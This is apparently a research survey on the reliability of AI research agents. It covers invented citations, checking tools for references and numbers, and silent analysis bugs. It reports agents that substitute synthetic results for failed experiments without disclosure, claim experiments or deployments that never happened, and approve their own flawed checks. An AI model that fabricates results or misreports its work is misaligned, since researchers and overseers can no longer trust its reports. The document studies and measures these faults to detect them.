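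The orchestrator introduced 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. In about 31 percent of these, it wrote something that its material did not support. In the others, it had a basis for the sentence but used material without a source, dropped the citation or gave an incomplete one. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related fault in chatbots that search the web. Some of their claims were supported by pages they had retrieved but never cited. A claim with a bad citation may therefore be true, but the reader cannot confirm it from the source given.

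### False references in published papers

False references have also appeared in published papers. People wrote these papers, many with help from language models. The cases show what peer reviewers miss, but they do not measure how often research agents make such errors.

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and listed 100 invented references in 53 of them, or 1.1 percent of the papers scanned. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero's staff checked every flagged reference by hand. At least three reviewers had read each paper. Ansari later classified 66 of the references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. GPTZero had already found 50 invented references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, another leading conference.

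The NeurIPS board replied that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For instance, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. GPTZero co-founder Edward Tian argued that citations matter especially in AI because results are hard to reproduce and readers need to trace them to something they can test.

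The board is right that a false reference reveals little about whether the experiments were sound, but the board's example fits the 27 mixtures better than the 66 references with no real counterpart. In either case, the authors did not check the reference against the source before publication.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), a larger audit with a stricter definition, examined accepted papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and the security conference USENIX Security. It counted only works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, and ignored wrong years, wrong venues and small variations in names. Usually, fewer than 1 percent of references met this definition. But papers cite many works, and about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two references that were likely invented. Some award-winning papers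 had them too.

This NeurIPS figure is well above that of GPTZero, which found at least one nonexistent source in 1.1 percent of papers. The two audits used different tools and definitions, so the true share is uncertain. The problem has continued in 2026. During final checks, the organisers of ACL, a language-processing conference, found that over 100 accepted papers cited nonexistent works, and rejected those papers.

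Counts of invented references can be badly wrong. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17 percent of references in 50 survey papers could not be found, then withdrew the figure in November. İlter explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) that the program that read the references from PDF files had damaged many of the identifiers. A new check of the original source files found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent.

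### How a reference checker works

Russinovich and colleagues used a program called RefChecker, which cost about four cents per paper in one of their scans. The project page, Russinovich's *RefChecker*, describes how it works:

1. The program extracts the references from a paper, if necessary with the help of a language model.
2. It looks up each reference in three scholarly databases and compares the title, authors, year, venue and identifiers.
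3. Fixed rules select the suspicious references. These include works that no database lists, identifiers that belong to another paper, and references with three or more authors of whom fewer than 60 percent match. A wrong year alone is not enough.
4. A language model searches the web for the exact title and authors, then rates the reference as likely, possibly or probably not invented.

This procedure can catch nonexistent sources and serious errors in the details. It can also catch a link to the wrong paper if the reference includes a title that doesn't match the linked paper. If an agent gives only a PubMed number, as in the vaccine example, there is no title to compare.

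Some invented references closely resemble real papers. İlter found nine that combined parts of real references with invented authors or altered titles, and two of these carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. Automatic checks also raise false alarms, because databases do not list every real work. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, ICLR 2026 reported a significant rate of false alarms from its automated check.

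RefChecker reads neither the sentence that cites a source nor the body of the source, so it cannot judge whether the source supports the claim. A paper full of unsupported claims can therefore get a clean result. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports that RefChecker found no errors in 26 of its references, and warns that this does not show that the sources support the claims.

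A tool called *RefVerifier* (2026) is designed to download the cited paper, confirm that it is the right one and compare it with the claim. The comparison requires a readable copy of the paper and a judgment about meaning. When Liu and colleagues had eight language models sort 1,453 citations by type of error, the errors that required understanding the text were the hardest for all eight.

### Which faults remain

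Agents rarely cite nonexistent papers when they take their references from a database. The audit of Google's ScientistTwo found none among 1,814 references. Fei and colleagues found invented or untraceable sources in 26.4 percent of their runs, but a low rate per reference can produce such a figure. If each reference has a 1 percent chance of being invented, a report with 30 references has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one invented reference (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). The risk is higher when an agent answers from memory or writes web addresses itself.

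Copying citation details from a database should also prevent most errors in them, although none of these tests measured that in agents. Tay expects two problems to remain: small errors already in the database, and citations of real papers that don't support the claims. The evidence from OpenBioRQ suggests that links to the wrong paper will also remain a problem. A database lookup alone doesn't prevent wrong links or unsupported claims, because both depend on how the agent matches a source to a sentence.

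People make these mistakes too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of the medical literature, which estimated that 25.4 percent of citations misreported their source and 11.9 percent did so seriously. The rates in OpenBioRQ are not clearly worse, but the comparison is loose because the definitions differ and Jeong's judges mostly read only abstracts.

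## Do agents report results they never obtained?

Some agents invent results, but they now more often report a real number as the result of a different experiment, or claim to have finished work that they never did. Outsiders find these faults harder to detect than false references, because anyone can look up a reference in a database, but only the agent's own files show what its experiments produced.

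### The 80 percent figure from 2025

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported a widely cited early figure of eight in ten research topics where an agent's results rested on synthetic or placeholder data instead of the planned experiment. The agent chose an idea, wrote a proposal, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The study collected 201 topics from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences, but ran experiments on only ten to keep the work manageable. It tried several language models for the ideas and the writing, while Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did all the experiments.

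Two model judges found these cases by reading the code and logs. Human experts also reviewed the papers, but they relied mostly on the text and could notice only implausible values. One reviewer objected that random sampling should score about 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. The judges caught more cases than the experts because they could see in the code where the numbers came from.

Chen and colleagues then used the logs to trace how the agent came to report such data. Typically, a program had crashed or needed software that the agent could not get to work. The agent wrote code that generated plausible results and carried on without reporting the failure. A later step wrote the paper from a summary of the results, and that summary may not have mentioned that they were simulated.

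The agent did this although its instructions included the line "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data." A similar instruction had stopped the first AI Scientist from inventing tables. But the instructions in MLR-Bench also required a program that ran without errors, comparisons with baselines and figures that were not empty. They did not cover what to do if an experiment could not run. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to prioritize output that looked complete, but they did not test this, for example by giving the agent an explicit way to report a failure.

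The 80 percent figure includes simulated results as well as invented numbers, and it does not separate papers that disclosed a simulation from papers that hid it. Suppose the bird-song agent generated artificial recordings, ran both classifiers on them and reported the scores. Those scores would be real program outputs, and the paper would be false only if it described them as results on real recordings.

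In a second check, Chen and colleagues counted only made-up results and experiments that an agent reported but never performed. They compared their agent with the second version of the AI Scientist on the same ten topics. These faults appeared in more than half of their agent's papers and in almost all of the AI Scientist's. Human annotators confirmed the faults, but they examined only those that a model judge had flagged, so the true count could be higher.

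These results come from ten topics, most of them about trustworthy AI, and from models that have long been superseded. They show how an agent can turn a failed experiment into a reported result, but not how often current agents do this.

### Later counts of invented results

In the larger audit by Fei and colleagues, agents made up results in 15.6 percent of runs. The rate varied widely by model, from 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 percent for Qwen3.7-Max. *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests agents on long analyses of biological data, found a similar difference. Synthetic or placeholder output accounted for 20 percent of Grok 4.3's classified failures, but at most 7 percent for any other combination of model and harness. These are percentages of failures, so the percentages of all attempts are lower.

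In *K-Bench* (2026), three model judges assessed 1,602 runs on real scientific requests. They reported overclaiming in 31.4 percent of their assessments, and at least one of overclaiming, invented results and invented citations in 32.3 percent. They therefore reported invention without overclaiming in only about 0.9 percent of assessments, though these figures do not show how often they reported both.

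### Real numbers in the wrong place

An unsupported number in a paper may be misattributed instead of invented. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set out to measure how often this happens, using the papers from *Into the Unknown*, which come with the agents' complete working files. They selected 256 numbers from 18 papers and gave each one of four labels:

- Traceable: the files contain this value, allowing for rounding, for the quantity that the paper describes.
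- Wrong source: the value appears only as something else, such as the result of a different experiment, metric or run.
- Not found: nothing in the available files supports the value.
- Not a claim: the number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or the program extracted it by mistake.

They labelled 158 numbers traceable, 47 wrong source, 6 not found and 45 not a claim. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers did appear somewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that the team's automatic checker had approved. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the 18 papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81 percent of the unsupported numbers were wrong source.

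The table gives one example of each recurring pattern.

| What went wrong | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | Error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different ablation run |
| Wrong model | Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| Wrong aggregation | Average error over three random seeds | The error for one seed, or an absolute error instead of a relative one |
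| Wrong condition | Error of 0.144 for a control that used raw inputs | The error of a version that used a learned encoder |
| Setting reported as a result | Result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value in a training configuration |
| Unrelated line | Overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

One of the more serious errors is reporting the baseline's fidelity as that of the agent's own method, which makes the comparison between the two meaningless.

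One member of the team labelled all 256 numbers, and a second independently labelled 48 of them. They agreed on 94 percent of the 48, with a kappa of 0.89, after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Before the corrections, kappa was 0.75. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 labels stayed the same and five changed to "wrong source". The study may therefore have missed some misattributed numbers.

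Chance matches are a more serious problem for the four-in-five figure. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so an invented number will often match one of them. For another purpose, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 1,351 numbers from the papers and added seven units in the last decimal place, which turns 0.4583 into 0.4590. Of these deliberately wrong values, 88 percent still matched something in the files. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, a similar share might have matched.

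We therefore cannot tell from the count alone whether misattribution is more common than invention. The kind of match is better evidence, because a baseline's fidelity or a single seed's error is closely related to the quantity in the paper, and the annotators traced only a few numbers to unrelated lines such as the timer. Misattribution probably explains most of the 47 cases, but the share may be somewhat lower than four in five.

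### Why the remedy changes

An auditor has to establish which result each number belongs to. Searching the files and flagging missing numbers would work if agents mostly invented their numbers, but it misses misattributed numbers because they are in the files. In the two sets of numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used for testing, a simple search found every traceable number but also accepted 95 and 87 percent of the unsupported ones.

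Developers need to detect and penalize invented results, and to trust an agent's other claims less if it invents them, but when an agent mixes up real results, they need to improve its records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents store each result under a descriptive name and that software copy the values from the files into the paper. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw, but they did not try it.

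This remedy has the same limit as copying references from a database. Copying values with software prevents invented numbers, but the agent still chooses which value to copy. Many of the agents in *Into the Unknown* already inserted computed values by reference instead of typing them. An agent that inserts the baseline's fidelity in the wrong row will still make the error, even though the number is copied exactly.

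### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program to trace each number to its source. It uses no language model, so anyone can reproduce its output exactly.

The program first extracts claims from the paper's source text by collecting every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts, indices and years. The evaluation also leaves out numbers with only one significant digit, because they match too many things. The program stores each claim with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters in running text, or the row label, column header and caption in a table.

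The program then lists the numbers in the result files that the agent's code wrote, such as data tables and logs. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number there may not have come from an experiment. It keeps each number's context, such as its name in the file. It also marks large blocks of raw data and ignores them when looking for a number's source.

It then matches a claimed number to any entry that rounds to it at the precision given in the paper. Percentages can match in either form, so 8.04 percent matches 0.0804.

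A matching value is only a candidate. To see whether it is the right one, the program compares the content words in the two contexts:

score = shared words / (√(distinct words in both contexts together) × √(words in the claim's context))

Suppose the claim's context has 9 content words and the entry's has 10, with 3 in common. That makes 16 distinct words, so the score is 3 / (4 × 3) = 0.25. An entry with 8 words, only one of them shared with the claim, would also make 16 distinct words, but the score would be 1 / (4 × 3), or about 0.08. Dividing by the combined total keeps long entries full of general terms from matching everything. The program keeps the highest score among the candidates and requires at least 0.12.

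A file with many similar results could still produce a high score by chance. The program therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the claimed one, and leaves the context unchanged:

decoy = claimed value + k × 10^(−d), for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10

Here d is the number of decimal places. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program then calculates how unusual the real score is:

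p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys)

The limit for p is 0.1. If no decoy scores as high as the claim, p is 1/11 (about 0.09) and the claim passes. If one decoy does, p is 2/11 (about 0.18) and the claim fails.

The program certifies a claim that passes both tests. It labels a claim untraced if its value matches no usable entry, and unattributed if the value matches one but the claim fails either test.

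Alfaqeeh and colleagues work through two claims. In the first, a paper reports that a measure called half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this value. The better match is 0.87487, which rounds to 0.8749. Its name, "half_chain_entropy_bits", shares several words with the sentence, and the entry scores 0.38. None of the decoys, from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high, so p is about 0.09. The program certifies the claim, and a human also labeled it traceable.

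In the second, a paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that uses raw sensor data. This value matches 24 entries, so a simple search would accept it. But the best match is a setting in a training configuration, and its score of 0.11 is just below the threshold, so the program leaves the claim unattributed. A human labeled the claim "wrong source".

### What the checker's verdicts are worth

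The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers that were claims. The annotators had labelled 78 of those 85 traceable, a precision of 92 percent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they could not have adjusted the thresholds to fit the labels. On eight papers they had set aside for a final test, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The two tests guard against different errors. Requiring shared words raised precision from 77 to 92 percent. Adding the decoys did not improve precision further, but the program then certified only 1.3 percent of deliberately wrong values, down from 18.9 percent. The decoys would therefore matter most if an agent did invent its numbers.

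This precision limits the checker to settling about a quarter of the numbers in a paper (23 percent in the final test). The annotators had labelled 80 of the 126 uncertified claims traceable, so anyone who treated a missing certificate as proof of a false number would be wrong more often than right.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it just below the cutoff, usually because one sentence reported several results. In 6 cases, neighbouring values in a dense table matched equally well. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one.

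Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95 percent of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. The paper suggests letting the checker certify the numbers it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

The team also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. On average it certified 76 percent of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63 percent in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8 to 17 percent for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents' numbers are easier to trace to a source, but some of the gap must have another cause. The checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers overall, and at that rate it could not have certified three quarters of GPT-6 Astra's numbers even if all of them were traceable. That agent's files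 probably also use names that are easier for the checker's word comparison to match.

A certificate shows only that a recorded result supports the number. If a bug or leaked test data inflated that result, the checker will still certify the number.

### A missing record is not an invented number

The annotators found nothing in the files to support six numbers, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not call any of them fabricated. Some came from earlier publications. The agent seems to have calculated others while writing, without saving them. The rest had no visible source. The agent may have invented them, or it may have deleted or never saved the results.

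Across the 99 papers, the share of numbers that matched no usable entry ranged from 0.8 to 6.6 percent, depending on the agent. These percentages don't show how many numbers were invented, because they include genuine numbers without a saved record and leave out invented numbers that happen to match an entry.

To show that an agent invented a number, an auditor needs evidence of how the number arose. In MLR-Bench, the logs recorded the failed experiment and the code generated the substitute results. In two papers from *Into the Unknown*, the program contained fixed values that the paper presented as computed. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), another test of research agents, allows graders to apply a penalty only if they have independently verifiable evidence. Otherwise, they record a suspicion that does not affect the score. One kind of violation, "fabricated execution", covers experiments that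 never ran and published numbers that an agent presents as its own results. Graders imposed one penalty in total across all the projects scored and all eight kinds of violation.

Such a strict rule avoids wrongly accusing agents that obtained their results but kept poor records, but it also misses any fabrication that left no evidence. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a result was fabricated, because most of the systems Ding and colleagues surveyed came without the records needed to repeat a run.

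### Claims of work that never happened

Agents also claim to have done experiments or checks that never took place. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in 68 of 135 papers. Fei and colleagues consider this worse than drawing too strong a conclusion from a real experiment, because the agent is reporting work it did not do. It is also worse than most misattribution, because someone has to do the missing work, whereas a misattributed result can be corrected in a minute if the right one is in the files.

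The judge's notes on *Into the Unknown*, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-read, contain many small cases of misreporting. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten random seeds, but the agent had run nine. A third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. The number checker would miss all three, because it skips whole numbers and does not examine descriptions of methods.

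Some errors could be either misattribution or a false claim of work. The paper that reported the error for one seed as the average over three is an example. If the agent ran the other two seeds, it copied the wrong entry; otherwise, it claimed two experiments that never happened. The reported number is the same either way, so an auditor has to check whether the other two runs exist.

The same fault is common in ordinary programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the summaries that agents give software developers after a task. In a random sample of 435 summaries, 37 percent contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work.

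They also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69 percent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In only 8 percent, it had credited real evidence to the wrong source, object or version. This is compatible with Alfaqeeh and colleagues' finding that most unsupported numbers are misattributed, because that study looked only at numbers, and wrong quantities made up 3 percent of the claims in this collection. The collection also over-represents errors that a user can notice, such as a program that still does not work.

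In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, and corrected this only after the user questioned the report. In another, an agent reported that a repaired service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy service was still running the old version. Yang and colleagues point out that the tests and the health check were real, so an evaluator that looked only at them would have accepted both reports.

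A check for finished work therefore has to start from the original task rather than the agent's own schedule, because Claude Fable 5 overlooked the four missing experiments when it relied on the schedule.

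## Why do bugs in analysis code go unnoticed?

When a program crashes, the agent sees the error message and can usually fix the bug within a few steps. A bug that doesn't cause a crash or other error produces no message, so the agent has no reason to look at the code again unless the result looks strange.

*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from computational materials science. In some tasks, the agent only wrote the input files for a simulation program and could not run it. In longer workflows, it ran every program itself. Across the three agents whose failures the paper analysed in detail, misuse of the software caused 18 failures, all in tasks where the agent could not run the program. Of the 50 failed workflow runs, 38 failed because of scientific errors, such as a wrong sign in a formula or a missing physical correction, and most of the others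 ran out of time. Such scientific errors often produce no error message.

A crash is harmless only if the agent fixes its cause, and in MLR-Bench the agent sometimes generated plausible results instead. But a crash leaves a trace in the logs, whereas a silent bug may be visible only in the code. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example from simulations of moving atoms. The results are obviously wrong if the agent sets the temperature to 3,000 kelvin instead of 300, but if it sets a time step of 3 femtoseconds, which is too long, the simulation finishes normally with corrupted results, and someone has to read the script to find the error.

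### A join that loses half the data

Suppose an ecologist visits four sites and sees 12 birds at site A, 8 at site B and none at C or D. The table of sightings has no rows for C and D, because there was nothing to record. The agent has to calculate the average number of birds per site, using the Python library pandas:

```python
import pandas as pd

sites = pd.DataFrame({"site": ["A", "B", "C", "D"]})
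sightings = pd.DataFrame({"site": ["A", "B"], "birds": [12, 8]})

wrong = sites.merge(sightings, on="site")
print(wrong["birds"].mean())    # 10.0

right = sites.merge(sightings, on="site", how="left").fillna(0)
print(right["birds"].mean())    # 5.0
```

By default, `merge` keeps only the sites that appear in both tables, so C and D disappear and the average is 20 / 2 = 10. In the correct version, `how="left"` keeps all four sites and `fillna(0)` enters a zero where there were no sightings, so the average is 20 / 4 = 5.

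An agent that adds `how="left"` but omits `fillna(0)` still gets an average of 10, because pandas skips missing values. The table now has four rows, so counting them would not reveal the mistake, and ten birds per site is a believable result.

Similar errors occur in real runs. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined the failures of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plan. It scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks. In 405 of these, or 38 percent of all tasks, it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting any problem. Besides coding errors, these cases include choices of the wrong data and some unsupported figures. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the rate may differ for other models.

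Two of the examples involve joins. In one, an agent lost a whole year of data because one table had no entry for that year. In the other, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but its program paired every entry in one with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

### Astrophysics: "Plausible but Wrong"

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source research agent, on 18 astrophysics tasks, 14 of which required a calculation with CAMB, a standard cosmology program. They ran each of these 14 tasks ten times on three systems, all based on GPT-4o-mini, and compared the resulting curves with reference curves.

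| System | Trials with usable output | Mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The model alone mostly wrote programs that produced no usable output, which any user would notice. CMBAgent without the documentation was more likely to mislead users with a silent error. In about 47 percent of its trials, or about three quarters of those with usable output, it gave CAMB mostly correct settings but calculated a badly wrong curve.

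The documentation prevented most of these errors, but the agent still failed two tasks almost every time. In one, it usually left out one option, which made the values wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, it correctly calculated a separate value for each angular scale, then replaced these values with their average. The documentation did not cover the units or the later processing steps that these tasks required.

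The other four tasks were closer to real research, and CMBAgent attempted each five times. It could retry a step after an error message, but this helps only with faults that produce one. One task was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 and how strongly it is concentrated towards the centre. The five mass estimates ranged from about 10 billion to 8 trillion times the mass of the Sun, and none was close to the published value. Two trials gave a concentration that Rawat and Flek call unphysical, and a third gave the highest value its program allowed. The agent did not warn about any of these problems.

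Many combinations of mass and concentration fit this galaxy's data, and an astronomer would be expected to report that. In the supernova task, the data similarly cannot determine the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe, without further information. The agent reported a value anyway, which only reflected the range it had assumed at the start. Rawat and Flek criticise the agent for adding this quantity without permission, but their own prompt asked for it. The agent's mistake was to present the value as a measurement.

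GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Two of the four research tasks were also designed to be impossible to answer fully from the data.

### Materials science and bioinformatics

Newer models also overlook warning signs. In one materials workflow, the agents had to calculate the magnetic properties of chromium nitride. An intermediate step describes the electrons by a set of compact functions. In successful runs, these functions had a spread of 25 to 28 square ångströms. In nine of the 15 failed runs, the spread was four to eight times larger or the calculation did not converge.

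The program printed this information each time, but the agent continued without changing the settings. Some of the resulting magnetic constants were off by up to 116 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers learn to recognise such warning signs through practice and seldom write them down, so models have little text to learn them from.

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten common bioinformatics analyses, such as finding genetic variants in DNA data. Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step, and three other models completed more than 90 percent. These rates don't show that the results were right, because the grader gave more weight to completion than to numerical accuracy. When Fa and colleagues deliberately corrupted input files, the agent noticed in only seven of the ten tasks. In two of ten, it used a decoy file that did not belong in the analysis.

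In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test on neuroscience data, errors also rarely kept the code from running. Most were mistakes about which trials or neurons to include, or what a variable meant.

### When the code and the described method differ

Fei and colleagues found that in 72.1 percent of runs, the code differed from the method the agent described. The computer runs only the code, so a mismatch with the description causes no error. In an example from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), an agent may say it excluded trial accounts when its database query includes them.

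In one of the 800 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash studied the gravitational waves that a small object emits as it spirals into a massive black hole. The question was whether LISA, a planned space observatory, needs predictions of these waves that include a subtle effect called the second-order self-force. The agent claimed to have included the effect and cited a real calculation of it, but its code used a short polynomial instead.

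The polynomial shifted the predicted wave by 2.5 to 2.9 radians, and the agent concluded that the second-order effect was essential for LISA. But the size of the shift depended on the polynomial's coefficients. Running the program would not have revealed this problem. Finding it required comparing the code with the claim, as Fei and colleagues did.

The 72.1 percent does not measure how often the code was wrong, because in some cases the code may be sound and the description out of date. The definition used also compares the code with the method in the agent's proposal, so the figure may include some justified changes of plan.

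### When a fault becomes the finding

A bug often produces a surprising result, and an agent that has to report a discovery can mistake that result for one. In 52.4 percent of 800 runs, the agent presented a bug, an anomaly in the code or random noise as a scientific insight.

For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rebuilt tauFisher, a method that estimates the body's internal clock time from gene activity, and tested its version on artificial data with a regular daily cycle. The program predicted about 11:30 for every sample. Its predictions were within two hours of the correct time in 16.7 percent of cases, the rate expected by chance, since a four-hour window covers a sixth of the day.

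The agent's version of tauFisher gave the same answer for every input, which probably meant that the code was broken. The agent instead concluded that tauFisher relies on more complicated patterns, found in real biological data but not in the artificial data. It could have tested this by running its version on data for which the original method is known to work. If its version had failed there too, the fault would have been in the agent's code.

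### How a check inherits the fault

A check can repeat the mistake it should catch, as in the Claude Fable 5 run where Lee and colleagues found a completion checker that reported 41 of 41 experiments done. In simplified form, the difference between that check and a sound one is one word:

```python
missing = [run for run in schedule if not finished(run)]   # finds 0
missing = [run for run in plan if not finished(run)]       # finds 4
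```

The first line is the agent's check. The second starts from the plan, so it would have found the four experiments the agent never scheduled.

An agent's review of its own work can fail in the same way. In another run, MiniMax-M3 calculated statistical power, the chance that a study of a given size detects a real effect. Its formula counted a factor of six twice, which raised the result to 23 percent; the standard formula gives roughly 8 to 14 percent. When the model reviewed its work, it did not flag the formula and called the calculation "the most publishable insight in the paper."

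*AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an agent calculated that a black hole's brightness was 560 times a theoretical limit. The correct ratio was about 0.5, but the agent wrote in its verification note that it had confirmed the formula and units. The experimenters had set this agent to be too trusting, so the case illustrates a worthless check but doesn't show how common such checks are.

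### Would unit tests help?

A unit test runs one piece of code on a small input and compares the output with the expected value. Unit tests are good at catching slips. For example, if the bird-song agent's noise function returned the original clip, a test that required its output to differ from its input would fail.

But the agent also has to choose the expected value. If it wrongly treats the average as covering only sites with sightings, it will enter 10 for the four-site example, and the faulty code will pass. A person or another agent who works out the expected value from the research question is more likely to enter 5.

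There is little direct evidence on how many analysis bugs agents catch with their own tests. The closest evidence comes from computer security. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs by seven agent systems and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its unit tests but still had security flaws. These results do not show how many faults the tests had already removed.

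### Data with a known answer

Another remedy is to run the analysis on data with a known correct answer. One way is to shuffle the values in each column, which destroys any real relationship between the columns. If the program still finds a strong effect, something is wrong. This test would expose a program that accidentally uses the outcome to predict itself, but not the faulty join, because shuffling 12 and 8 leaves their average at 10.

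*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to whole analyses by GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. It did so 100 times with the real data and 100 times with shuffled data, under small changes that should not affect the answer, such as irrelevant extra columns.

They conclude that a "yes" was not well supported for six datasets, but for five of them the agent's average answer was already on the "no" side. The sixth is more useful because the agent leaned towards "yes", with an average of 55.8, even though its answers overlapped too much with those it gave for shuffled data.

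Shuffled or simulated data can also reveal problems other than bugs. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), two leading agents looked for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, and reported a statistically significant one 54 and 88 percent of the time. An agent can produce such false positives with correct code by trying many analyses and choosing among the results.

Data with a planted effect can be used to test for the opposite error, where the program loses, reverses or distorts a real effect. Rewolinski and colleagues also created outcomes in which the other variables explained 0, 1 or 10 percent of the variation. As the planted effect grew stronger, the agent's answers generally moved in the right direction. However, the researchers did not plant bugs in the code, so neither experiment shows what share of bugs such checks would find.

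Planted data must also contain the feature that triggers the bug. If the agent tests its join on artificial sites that all have sightings, no rows disappear and the average is correct. An agent that overlooked empty sites when writing the code will probably leave them out of its test data too.

Agents also use artificial data to answer the research question itself, which is much riskier. GLM-5.2 tested whether a model benefits from combining text with another kind of data, but it built a dataset in which the text could add very little. It then concluded that combining the two did not help. In its own review, it noted that this result might follow from how it had made the data, but it kept the conclusion.

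Even a reference answer can contain a silent bug. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a task to compute the correlation between gene length and gene activity. The official solution first filtered out some of the data, a step that the instructions did not mention. An agent that followed the instructions exactly could therefore have received a failing grade.

### Independent reimplementation

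A second agent can reimplement the analysis from the method description, without seeing the original code. If the results differ, at least one version is wrong or the description is incomplete. This should be a good way to find slips and code that does not match the described method.

Comparing two agents' work exposes a bug only if the agents make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, most errors varied between repeated runs, so comparing runs could have revealed many of them. But in one materials task, a simulation file needed six element names, and all four agents tested supplied two. Three of them repeated the task five times each and made the same mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the software manual, whose example used only two types of atom. *El Agente Quntur* (2026) reports a similar case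 in quantum chemistry, where an agent left out the same required step in all five runs.

Two results can also differ for harmless reasons, so someone still has to find out why they differ. Fa and colleagues had GPT-5.2 repeat each bioinformatics task and found that, on average, two runs shared only 43 percent of all the genes or other items that either had listed. Some of this variation probably came from different but defensible choices. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that when agents could not reproduce a published social science result, the cause was often missing documentation or an inconsistency in the published values.

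### Making silent errors loud

Software can also stop some suspicious steps as they happen and give the agent an error message. RADAR, a system Yan and colleagues built for data analysis, rejects a join with no matching condition, which would have prevented the 25-row table. It also rejects a search for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", and shows the agent the values that exist.

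In Yan and colleagues' own tests, RADAR produced 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. The number rose to 377 when these checks and the repairs they trigger were switched off. Among the answers the agents delivered, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent. Errors in choosing the right data barely changed, from 17.6 to 15.6 percent, probably because RADAR leaves the model to interpret the question. The rules Yan and colleagues describe would probably not reject the faulty bird join either, since it specifies a matching column and returns a normal table.

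## Are the agent's comparisons fair?

Most machine-learning papers claim that a new method beats an older one. When an agent makes this claim, it can be false even if the code has no bugs and every reported number matches the files, because the agent may not have given the two methods an equal chance.

The bird-song agent, which adds artificial noise to its training recordings, creates a weak baseline if it adjusts the new classifier thirty times and never adjusts the old one. The agent might also choose a benchmark (a standard dataset with a scoring rule) that is too easy. Both classifiers might score 98 percent on clear recordings of three common species, which looks impressive but is little evidence of how well either would work at noisy sites.

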